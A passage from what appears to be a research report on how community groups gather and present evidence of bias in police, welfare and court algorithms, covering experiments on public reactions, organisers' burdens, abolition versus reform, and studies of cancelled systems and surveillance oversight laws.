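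These are large effects from small samples. At the train station, 15 of 29 people signed in the group that saw fewer Black prisoners, compared with 9 of 33 in the other group. If one fewer person had signed in the first group, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. The New York result is more secure, but its confidence interval still runs from about 9 to 34 percentage points.

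Both experiments also compared a stark disparity with a milder one. Neither included a group that saw no figures on race, so they cannot show whether campaigners would do better to leave those figures out. Rucker, Duker and Richeson (2024), in *Structurally unjust*, ran three further experiments with white Americans recruited online, two of which included such a group.

| Experiment | People | What they compared | Result for those who saw the figure or the higher figure |
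|---|---|---|---|
| Hetey and Eberhardt, California | 62 | 45% or 25% of prisoners Black | Fewer signed a petition for reform |
| Hetey and Eberhardt, New York | 164 | 60% or 40% Black | Fewer would have signed |
| Rucker and colleagues, first | 241 | 60% or 40% Black | No difference in support for three-strikes laws |
| Rucker and colleagues, second | 245 | 40% Black, or no figure on race | More support for three-strikes laws |
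| Rucker and colleagues, third | 873 | 40% Black, with the Black share of the population, or no figure on race | Less support for harsh policies |

The first of the later experiments used nearly the same figures as the one in New York, with more people, and found no effect. The other two found small effects in opposite directions, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation towards harsher policy and a fifth towards milder policy. Hetey and Eberhardt had explained the backlash by a change in how much people worried about crime, but none of the three experiments found that the figures caused one. These experiments were not exact repeats, though, because people answered about different laws and rated their support on a scale, which is easier than signing a petition in front of a stranger.

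In the largest experiment, Rucker and colleagues told people the Black share of the population, 13 per cent, as well as the Black share of prisoners, so that people could see the disparity. They also replaced the question about one law with questions about 12 policies. Either change could have altered the result, so the experiment does not show that the population figure made the difference.

The researchers found a more consistent pattern in what people already believed. Among those who favoured equality between groups, people who thought racism works mainly through laws and institutions were less supportive of harsh punishment than people who blamed prejudiced individuals. They measured these beliefs but did not try to change them, so the pattern does not prove that explaining institutional racism would reduce support for harsh punishment.

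Studies of other subjects are just as mixed. Stephens-Dougan (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 591 white Americans and found that information about racial disparities in Covid-19 made racially prejudiced people less supportive of safety precautions. In a larger experiment, about 1,500 white Americans read about Covid in general, about its unequal effects, or about those effects with a short explanation of their systemic causes. The researchers thought the explanation might prevent a backlash, but the results disappointed them, according to Mother Jones. A Northwestern University working paper, *Framing Intergroup Inequality as Structural Improves White American Support for Equity-Enhancing Policy*, reports more success with economic policy. Support for taxing the rich may be easier to win than support for shorter prison sentences, which raise fears of crime.

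### Are people less angry at an algorithm?

People may also react less strongly to discrimination when a computer does it. In the main experiment in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women for engineering jobs. Some read that a human recruiter had rated women lower, and others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the human's decisions and 61 at the algorithm's.

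The difference in anger was 0.42 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the human recruiter would be angrier about 62 per cent of the time. The researchers first tested 240 people and found no significant difference, then recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But they had registered the larger sample in advance, the result held after a correction for testing twice, and the same pattern appeared in five further experiments. In the largest of these, with 1,503 people in Britain, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

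The researchers tested whether motive explained the gap in outrage. People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the recruiter, and this statistically accounted for the gap. In another experiment, some of the 783 participants learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. They were as outraged as people who had read about a human recruiter. Outrage was lowest when the algorithm came from a company with a good record on equality, although it had done the same thing.

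Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, the gap was wider for those who thought they knew a lot about AI. Describing the algorithm as if it were a person with tastes and opinions made people think it was more prejudiced, but it did not make them more outraged.

The gap also shrank when people were asked about the company. Before they knew of any discrimination, they disliked the company more if it used an algorithm. Once they knew, they were about equally outraged at the company whether it had relied on an algorithm or a recruiter. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly found that people blamed an AI system's developers and users more when it discriminated, though they did not react to the system itself in the same way. In a different comparison, Bigman and colleagues found that people judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly, and were less likely to hold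 it legally liable, if it had used an algorithm.

Even the finding about motive is in doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more sexist than a human who had done the same thing. This result comes from a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the longer series of experiments, which Bigman also worked on. But it suggests that people's reactions depend on details of the story that nobody has yet identified.

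### Presenting a finding

The motive experiments suggest that campaigners should name the people who made the decisions. Readers who learn only that an algorithm wrongly matches Black women will tend to blame the machine. They can judge a human choice if they also learn that British police chiefs raised the threshold, then lowered it again a month later because forces wanted more leads. Naming the decision-makers is also more accurate, because the software did not choose its threshold. But campaigners need evidence before they claim that anyone was prejudiced, and in most of these cases they have none.

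Communities should also choose which disparity to present first. Prison statistics describe people whom courts have convicted, so a frightened reader can take them as proof that Black people are dangerous. An error rate is harder to read that way. ProPublica found that 45 per cent of Black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high score, and these people had stayed out of trouble, as far as the records showed. If it had reported only that Black defendants had higher scores, some readers might have concluded that they deserved them. The experiments make it reasonable to guess that error rates are less open to this reading, but none of them compared an error rate with a raw disparity.

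Readers also need something to compare an algorithm with. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) tested how criticism of algorithms affects managers. Managers who were also shown the status quo for comparison viewed the algorithm more positively and were more willing to recommend it. Allegheny County used this argument to defend its child welfare score, comparing it with decisions made before the tool. If campaigners don't compare an algorithm with human staff, the authority can choose the comparison itself.

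These experiments differ greatly from a real campaign. The studies of prison figures recruited only white Americans, and Bigman and colleagues asked about hiring by private companies. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) did cover bail decisions, but it compared algorithms that favoured different groups rather than comparing an algorithm with a judge. Almost everyone in these studies read a short text and answered at once, whereas a councillor may hear about a system for months from residents, police and lawyers. The Dutch reporters' figure of 98 per cent was as stark as any in the experiments, and a minister halted the student grant algorithm because of it. Ministers had just been through the child benefit scandal, and no experiment has tested how officials react after such a scandal.

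## What does the work cost the people who do it, and why do some refuse?

Collecting counter-data takes campaigners' time and money and causes them distress, and it may compromise the privacy of the people they record. Some community organisers therefore collect data sparingly or refuse to collect it at all. Others object to the aim, because they want to abolish police surveillance and think evidence of bias mainly helps the police repair it.

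Manuela, as Crooks and Currie call her, was a 21-year-old organiser in South Los Angeles when researchers interviewed her in February 2020. Her group kept a database of killings by police, and part of her job was to add details from police reports and court transcripts. The database had brought the group a lot of press attention, but Manuela had mixed feelings about the project. She warned that recording these deaths could traumatise people who already lived with police violence. Other organisations, including university researchers, used the data without helping to pay for its upkeep. They also often left out the victims' names, which for her defeated the purpose, because "it's more important to have stories with the numbers."

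Others describe similar strain. D. Brian Burghart, the founder of Fatal Encounters, left his job as a newspaper editor in March 2016 to run the site full time, according to his old paper, the Reno News & Review (2019). The site had 26,000 records by May 2019 and about 31,000 when he spoke at the 2021 meeting of police-data collectors, an increase of nearly 40 a week. He told the meeting that he often felt as if the dead were in the room with him. He publishes their names so that relatives can add what the police account leaves out.

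Collecting data can be easier than using it. NACDL reports that Poder in Action, a group in Phoenix, Arizona, gathered 10,000 surveys about policing and then left them unanalysed for a year because nobody knew how to analyse that many. Berkeley Copwatch, which films the police in California, tries to offer legal referrals and company in court to everyone whose experience it records. That limits how many people's experiences it can record.

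### The burden of proof

Crooks and Currie argue that these burdens come from an unfair demand for proof. Governments already publish figures on crime, illness and unemployment, so they know some neighbourhoods fare much worse than others, and the residents know it from experience. When officials still ask for proof, the people being harmed have to produce it. Organisers spend time on clerical work that they could have spent building support, and residents' own accounts start to count for less than data.

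The people who do the work also tend to benefit less from it than others do. Crooks and Currie cite a study by Richard Heeks and Satyarupa Shekhar (2019) of four projects in Kenya, India and Indonesia in which poor residents helped to map their own neighbourhoods. Some residents gained pay or skills, but outside organisations and data professionals gained more. Officials may also ignore the evidence, because governments often choose policies for reasons that have little to do with it.

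Crooks and Currie conclude that communities should use data to mobilise their own side. They call this "agonistic" data practice, after a school of political theory which holds that democracy depends more on open conflict than on consensus. One example is the Occupy movement's slogan "We are the 99 percent", which used a statistic about inequality to invite people to join. Another is a list of people killed by police in Los Angeles County, in which the Youth Justice Coalition put quotations from families and witnesses beside the dates and addresses.

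Some officials ask for proof of problems they already accept. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) describes a public meeting about a new study of evictions in the San Francisco Bay Area. A representative of the regional housing authority said the authority knew what the problems were but needed "data to back it up".

Researchers can impose the same burden. Four of the people who had worked on the 2015 count of police killings in Los Angeles later criticised their own approach in *Getting Ourselves Together* (Pierre, Crooks and colleagues, 2021), which they wrote with Crooks. The paper uses the term "epistemic burden" for the work people do when more privileged groups ask them to explain or prove their own oppression. This work takes energy they need for other things, and their listeners may respond with hostility. Listeners who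 are persuaded may get the credit for caring.

### Does the state already know?

The claim that the state already knows is true in only some of the cases in this report. British police chiefs knew for more than a year that their face recognition software was biased, and Rotterdam's officials had tested their own fraud model. Residents did not need to measure anything in these cases, because the authorities only had to publish what they knew.

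The FBI did not know how many people the police killed. According to Johnson and Christiansen (2020), Burghart founded Fatal Encounters after he looked for a national database and found none. The official record may get worse. The Prison Policy Initiative, an American research group, says the federal government is "actively eliminating its own initiatives to enhance police accountability".

Crooks and Currie could answer that officials don't need an exact total to know that police violence falls heavily on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That knowledge is enough for someone who has already decided to act, but not for choosing a safer threshold for a face matching program or showing that staff, rather than software, caused most of a disparity, as in the Dutch student grant checks.

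### When better data did not help

The best evidence that officials can ignore good data comes from audits of toilets and rubbish collection in Cape Town, not from work on algorithms. The Social Justice Coalition, an activist group, organised audits in which residents of Kayelitsha, a large township, compared the city's sanitation services with what the city was supposed to provide. According to Andrus and colleagues, city officials treated the first report as an attack on their legitimacy and denied that its findings were valid. They responded in much the same way to a second audit.

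For the third, the organisers tried to make the method too rigorous to attack. They had three days to collect and analyse the data before a public meeting with elected officials. Residents suggested political reasons for the poor service, but the organisers largely set these aside because the available data could not easily support them. The city still disputed the results. A later guide for such audits warned of a "Data Trap", in which campaigners keep gathering evidence for officials who have already decided to reject it.

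The case supports Crooks and Currie, but it does not show that another tactic would have worked better on the same officials. The audits also helped residents, one of whom said they could now answer critics with "scientific evidence". The people who collected the data learned how neighbours elsewhere were affected. Officials do sometimes listen. The Dutch government halted its student grant algorithm after a survey of 32 lawyers that was far less rigorous than the audits.

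Data work can also change what a group cares about. Sarah T. Hamid, an activist with the Carceral Tech Resistance Network, recalled that her group "became obsessed" with filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet, and after a week began to ask why.

### Choosing when to count

Most organisers neither trust data completely nor reject it. In *Radical Numeracy*, a conference poster based on 80 interviews with community organisers, Saengsouvanna and Crooks (2026) found that they judge a data project by how well it fits their relationships, values and political commitments. The organisers often use data to confront officials, for example by shaming or exposing them, but refuse to create or share records that could harm people. Saengsouvanna and Crooks call this approach "radical numeracy".

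The poster describes how organisers think and does not test whether their tactics work. *Narrativity, Audience, Legitimacy* (Pei, Olgado and Crooks, 2022), an earlier study based on nine interviews, describes Harvey, an organiser in the American South who helped to run a free grocery stall. The stall could have received more food if it had recorded who came. His group refused because undocumented immigrants would have stayed away. But Harvey also needed figures on HIV to get resources for fighting the disease.

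These choices are consistent because they depend on what the state does with a list. *Grassroots Data Activism* (Pei and Crooks, 2023) describes an organiser who learned in the 1990s that showing more AIDS cases could force the government to pay for more treatment. He was much warier of counting undocumented people, because the government might use the records to deport them.

Polly, a housing organiser, was uncomfortable for a different reason. Her friend Dan, a white data scientist, could convince politicians that evictions were a serious problem, while they dismissed people who had been evicted. She valued his help but wanted to reject the idea that campaigners need "a Dan in the room". She still used data. When a legislator produced a map showing that her whole city had broadband, her allies answered with their own figures.

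Stop the Sweeps, a group in Seattle, has gone further and disputes the city's figures without producing any of its own. The city's public dashboard on homelessness shows how many shelter offers people received and accepted, how many camps the city closed, and how many pounds of debris it removed. The group's volunteers go to the camps when the city clears them, help people move, and post accounts of what they see. They report that city workers threw away a disabled person's mobility aid, that some shelter offers came only during the clearance, and that many people got no offer at all. According to Andrus and colleagues, these accounts challenge the meaning of "debris" and "shelter offers" without accepting the city's terms. They doubt that a count would add much, and it could take volunteers away from helping people.

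The accounts show that the city's categories hide real losses, but they cannot show how often, which is the first thing a councillor who trusts the dashboard will ask. The group's approach had not stopped the clearances when Andrus and colleagues studied it, though a count might not have stopped them either.

### Risks to the people in the records

Manuela wanted victims' names in the database, but a living person who has complained about the police may want their name left out. Removing the name is often not enough to hide who they are, because if a published complaint gives the date, the street and the person's age, the officer involved will probably know who made it.

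The police-data collectors discussed these risks at length at their meeting. NACDL reports that publishing a person's complaint can expose them to retaliation, weaken a later lawsuit or help a prosecutor if they are charged. Police can demand campaigners' recordings with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Even official records are unsafe to republish without checking, because police often make mistakes when they black out personal details, according to Chaclyn Hunt of the Invisible Institute, a non-profit newsroom in Chicago.

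Asking for permission doesn't always give people a free choice. A defendant may let a lawyer share the case file for fear that refusing would lead to a worse defence. Participants suggested that lawyers wait until the case is over before asking, and that people be able to limit how long, and for what purpose, others may use their story.

Campaigners can put people at risk just by asking an authority to keep better data. To measure whether police treat gay or undocumented people worse, officers would have to ask people about their sexuality or immigration status, and the government would keep the answers on file. The Dutch student grant audit avoided part of this problem by relying on the national statistics office. This works only where a statistics office already has the information, has the public's trust, and is willing to help.

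### Reform or abolition

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which helped end two predictive policing programmes in Los Angeles, objects to campaigns about bias for another reason. It wants to abolish police surveillance and, eventually, the police. Proving that a program is biased gives the authority a fault to fix. The authority can then buy a less biased version or write new rules, and it keeps its power over the same people with a better defence.

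The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has evidence that this happens. A month after the police ended LASER, a law professor emailed a deputy chief with ideas for "predictive policing 2.0", with more focus on police accountability. PredPol's maker, which had called itself "The Predictive Policing Company", changed its slogan to "Data-Driven Community Policing". A stronger example comes from Britain, where the Home Office promised a new face recognition algorithm "without bias" after tests of its software became public, while police expanded their use of the technology. Police might well have done so anyway, but the finding of bias did not stop them.

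The Coalition distrusts oversight laws for similar reasons. New York City's POST Act of 2020 has the police write their own policies for surveillance tools and assess the tools' impact. Within months, its supporters were calling it weak and accusing the police of evading it. The Coalition also obtained emails about a presentation Brian Hofer gave to the Los Angeles police. Hofer runs Secure Justice, which promotes laws on how cities approve surveillance. He told the police that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected".

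Each council vote to keep San Diego's licence plate readers made the system look more legitimate, but the votes also gave opponents repeated chances to end it, and they eventually won. Their win may not last, since the city had already switched off its streetlight cameras once before.

Rahman, the lawyer who works with the Coalition, argues that reform has made policing more dangerous before. In the 1960s, public anger at police dogs and fire hoses helped to produce federal laws that paid for new equipment and more militarised tactics. He also challenges people who want to remove only the data, arguing that police will then go back to the personal prejudice it was supposed to replace.

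The Dutch student grant case supports him, since scrapping the points system alone would have left most of the disparity. In Allegheny County, however, call screeners' decisions were less unequal than the tool's. Rahman's history shows that reform can expand police power, but not that people would have suffered less without reform.

### What partial reforms have done

Reformers answer that people whom the police stop this week cannot wait for abolition. The strongest example in their favor is New York's "stop and frisk". NACDL reports that a lawsuit forced the police to publish regular data on whom they stopped and why, and that these data supported further lawsuits and a change in policy. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the police had been carrying out the stops unconstitutionally. By the police department's count, stops fell from about 686,000 in 2011 to about 13,000 in 2019. The fall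 began before the ruling, and officers did not record every stop, but unrecorded stops could not plausibly explain most of the fall.

Nearly nine in ten of the people stopped in 2019 were Black or Latino, about the same share as in 2011. Abolitionists can fairly say that the police kept the same priorities, but the police stopped hundreds of thousands fewer people a year. Whether that is a great success or almost none depends on whether harm is measured by the number of people stopped or by the racial share.

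Records have also helped in smaller ways. Research on Chicago's gang database supported a class action against the police and lobbying for a city ordinance. Berkeley Copwatch credits its records with helping to win a temporary court order against taking homeless people's property during clearances. A 2018 California law opened certain police files to the public. A reporter used it to get more than 1,000 records of shootings by Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies, some dating back to 1984, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Unforeseen personal challenges almost derailed my project. Here's what got me back*. Many records still seemed to be missing.

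Abolitionists also use such records. Angélica Cházaro of Seattle Solidarity Budget, a coalition that wants to move money away from the police, told the 2021 meeting that "we have all the data we need to make the case". But she added that her side sometimes uses data to identify the officers with the worst records, so that the city can lay them off first. At a 2022 panel the coalition organised against ShotSpotter, speakers explained why nobody should trust the system's data. One of them then said "the data doesn't lie" when defending the community's own spending plan.

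Some interviewees in Chicago said that many Black residents ask for more police. A Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, found that 81 per cent of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. The poll did not cover surveillance software, or whether people would rather spend the money on something else. But the result means that a group campaigning for abolition on behalf of a Black neighbourhood may be asking for something most residents do not want, even if they would gladly support the group against a biased algorithm.

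## What do comparisons across many cases show about when it works?

Abolitionists and reformers both argue from a few well-known cases, which may be unusual. The largest collection of government cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. The researchers did most of the work between February and September 2020, by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and government documents. They also studied 12 cases in depth, including LASER and SyRI, and interviewed 23 people.

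Policing and the courts accounted for 32 of the 61 systems, and welfare and benefits for 12. In 18 cases a government had banned a technology such as facial recognition, apparently before its police had adopted it. The researchers then recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. These were the most common:

| Factor | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
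| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

With four smaller categories included, the average is 2.4 factors per system. Officials raised doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as concerns about bias or privacy, which fits what happened to LASER and Chicago's heat list. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints.

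Evidence of bias seems to have mattered most in the bans on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that banned it because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy. They credit the influence of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found in *Gender Shades* (2018) that commercial software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. That software guessed a person's sex rather than matching faces, so the study was only indirect evidence about police systems. But most of the councils were banning a tool their police did not yet rely on, which is easier than switching off a system in daily use.

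### The missing survivors

The study cannot show which factors cause cancellations, because it includes no systems that survived. Journalists had investigated 24 of the 61 cancelled systems. If 600 similar systems were still running and journalists had investigated 240 of them, about 9 per cent of both the investigated systems (24 of 264) and the others (37 of 397) would have been cancelled, which would suggest that press attention made no difference. If journalists had investigated only 30 of the 600, 44 per cent of the investigated systems would have been cancelled, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The 61 cases are compatible with both possibilities.

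The way the researchers found cases also biases the results towards some factors. They relied partly on news reports, so they were more likely to find systems that journalists had covered than ones that agencies had quietly dropped. They also usually had to accept officials' public reasons, and an agency may prefer to call a system ineffective than to admit that it discriminates. A public register of government algorithms would help with the first problem by listing the systems still in use. Redden and colleagues recommended one, and noted that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had registers.

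Public bodies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before stopping them. Of these, 17 had received critical media coverage and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. If the researchers counted media coverage the same way throughout, it was a factor for 55 per cent of the systems that had been in use but 23 per cent of the rest. It may take publicity to stop a system already in use, or journalists may mainly write about systems that are already affecting people.

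The counts also don't show how long authorities can keep a system running despite opposition. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which automatically accused benefit claimants of having been overpaid, ran for nearly four years. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud ran for about two. Both wrongly accused thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence. According to Redden and colleagues, both continued despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Each of these would be counted as a cause of the cancellation, although for years it had not been enough to stop the system.

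### Later datasets

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 algorithms that organisations had abandoned, and described six phases that campaigns against them go through: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A failed campaign could go through most of the same phases. The study also defines abandonment as a decision by those in charge that is "usually due to calls from below", so it cannot test whether pressure from below makes abandonment more likely.

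Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, came closer to including systems that survived. They searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, and found 91 (about 4 per cent) in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Concerns about bias or discrimination contributed to 41 of the 91 cases.

The 4 per cent figure is rough. The database covers companies as well as governments, some entries do not concern a system that anyone could switch off, and contributors may not update an entry when a system ends years later. Some apparent victories did not last, and Chappidi and Singh left these out. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and then revived it with a new board. They analysed the reasons only for the 91 abandoned systems, so they could not compare successful complaints with failed ones.

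They also surveyed people who build or manage AI. The answers covered 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Development problems, such as poor data, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in three. A database of scandals is likely to contain more ethical objections than a survey of developers. The survey was small, and many of the projects were internal tools unknown to the public, so it is weak evidence about police or welfare software. But it suggests that public records miss practical reasons for abandonment that insiders know about.

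### Laws that require a council vote

Some American cities require their council to approve surveillance technology before the police can buy or use it. The ACLU, which has promoted these laws since 2016, counts 24 places with them, home to more than 18 million people. A typical law makes the police publish how a tool works, how they will use it and how it could affect residents, and then report on it every year. The ACLU's model bill goes further and allows approval only if the tool will not be discriminatory or have a disparate impact. Under that standard, campaigners' evidence of bias would give the council a legal reason to reject a tool.

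Local surveillance laws do not always lead to active oversight. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of the 14 places. Four, all fairly small, showed no activity, and the other three were too new or too poorly documented to judge. Eight of the laws gave residents some right to sue, but only three banned the secrecy agreements that vendors often demand, which can keep the public and the courts from learning how a tool works.

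Councils rarely reject police surveillance technologies under oversight laws. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* examines four West Coast cities up to early 2022. By September 2021 Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. In Berkeley the police review commission had approved all four it reviewed. San Francisco's police listed 44 technologies, but only two had an approved policy, and the law let police keep using the others while awaiting approval. Most of these tools were already in use when the laws passed, and a council may find it harder to take a tool away than to refuse a new one.

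Councils can also reject what their resident and expert advisers recommend. Seattle's advisory group wanted the police to delete licence plate data after 45 days instead of 90. The police defended their licence plate readers with six undated examples of arrests, and the council kept the 90-day period.

But a count of refusals leaves out requests that the police withdraw. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, written by campaigners for these laws, reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, dropped requests for plate readers and video analysis software after councillors objected. In Oakland, California, the Chamber of Commerce wanted to spend a $75,000 grant on cameras in Chinatown and share the footage with the police. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission opposed the plan, and the money went to street lighting.

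The review process can also lead to a ban. Oakland's commission found a forecasting function in a crime analysis tool that the police had submitted, and the city soon banned predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The ban took effect in January 2021. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) reports that Oakland had approved seven other technologies, some with limits. For example, the police could have drones but could not buy them with city money. In Seattle, a resident's records request exposed a detective's unauthorised use of Clearview AI, a face recognition service. Campaigners who objected to face recognition's racial bias then won a county-wide ban on government use of it.

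Compliance is the weakest part. Oakland's commission found that the police had not audited their plate readers, documented requests to share the data, or sent the council annual reports. It also found that officers made most of their searches within 48 hours of collecting the data, although they kept it for two years. The readers had been decisive in only one of the cases it examined. The commission recommended a two-year ban on the readers. Its chair, the campaigner Brian Hofer, sued the city in 2021, but the police could keep using the readers in the meantime.

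Even a working approval process may pay little attention to bias. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Seattle staff who carried out the law did not regard any technology on their list as algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The staff focused on privacy and data collection. A member of the city's advisory group told Southerland that most of its recommendations concerned how long to keep data. Someone who complained that a tool wrongly matched Black people more often would therefore be raising an issue the staff had not considered.

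Few people comment anyway. Seattle received comments from an average of nine members of the public on each technology. About 11 per cent of commenters were Black and 1 per cent were Latino, while each group made up 7 per cent of residents. The commenter percentages are unreliable because so few people commented. The city's own review concluded that it was mainly hearing from white residents of neighbourhoods that were not heavily watched.

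The laws do give campaigners information they would otherwise have to fight for. In October 2020 a committee of the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the police for ShotSpotter's alerts, response times and resulting arrests, and for gunshots that people had reported but the sensors had missed. Data on missed gunshots would help measure the system's accuracy, which the inspector general's review in Chicago did not measure.

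James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, argue that transparency measures can leave the inequalities behind a system in place. The police in Southerland's four cities did keep most of their tools, and gained official approval for some of them, but they would probably have kept the tools without the laws too. In San Diego, police pressure led the council to exempt officers on federal task forces from the city's approval law, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), an advocacy group. But the law also required a public hearing and a council vote, and opponents of the licence plate readers eventually won a decision of that kind.

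### Conditions that may help

Four conditions are often present when an authority gives way: an outside body with the power to intervene, access to official records, support from journalists, and an argument besides bias, such as cost or failure. One way to test each condition is to look for systems that survived despite it and systems that ended without it.

| Condition | Ended with it | Survived despite it | Ended without it |
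|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body that can order changes | SyRI | London's Gangs Matrix, for five years after the regulator's order | Chicago's heat list |
| Official records that outsiders obtained | LASER | COMPAS in Broward County | Dutch student grant checks |
| A press investigation | Sweden's sick-child benefit profile | British police face matching software | Rotterdam's fraud score |
| An argument about cost or failure | Chicago's gunshot sensors | COMPAS scores for violence | Dutch student grant checks |

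None of the four is essential or enough by itself. They could still make success more likely, but the evidence for that varies.

The second argument has the most support, since doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor among the 61 systems. It probably works best when the system's users share those doubts. Chicago's police had found no good use for the heat list, so they lost little by dropping it. British police valued the leads from their face matching software and went back to a setting they knew was biased. This support is weaker if officials sometimes cite poor performance to avoid discussing discrimination.

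There is fairly good evidence that involving an outside body helps. Of the 31 systems that authorities stopped after putting them into use, 18 ended following a review or legal challenge. But reviewers and claimants may choose the worst systems, which authorities might eventually have dropped anyway. The outside body's powers also matter, since the court in The Hague could declare the law behind SyRI unlawful, while Seattle's advisers could only make recommendations.

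The effect of press support is harder to judge. Journalists often reveal that a system exists, and they prompted the Dutch government to investigate its student grant checks. But critical coverage accompanied nearly all of the 12 government reviews, so the data cannot separate the effect of the coverage from that of the review. The researchers also found some of their cases through news reports.

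The evidence is weakest for records laws as a direct cause of cancellation. Much of the evidence against LASER and COMPAS came through these laws, but only LASER ended, and the Dutch reporters got their evidence from lawyers. Records laws may still help indirectly by giving journalists and reviewers material to investigate.

Timing may matter as much as any of these. The 18 early bans suggest that a technology is easier to stop before an agency depends on it, but nobody has counted the councils that considered and rejected a ban. A recent scandal can also help, as the child benefit affair did in the Netherlands, though campaigners cannot control when one happens.
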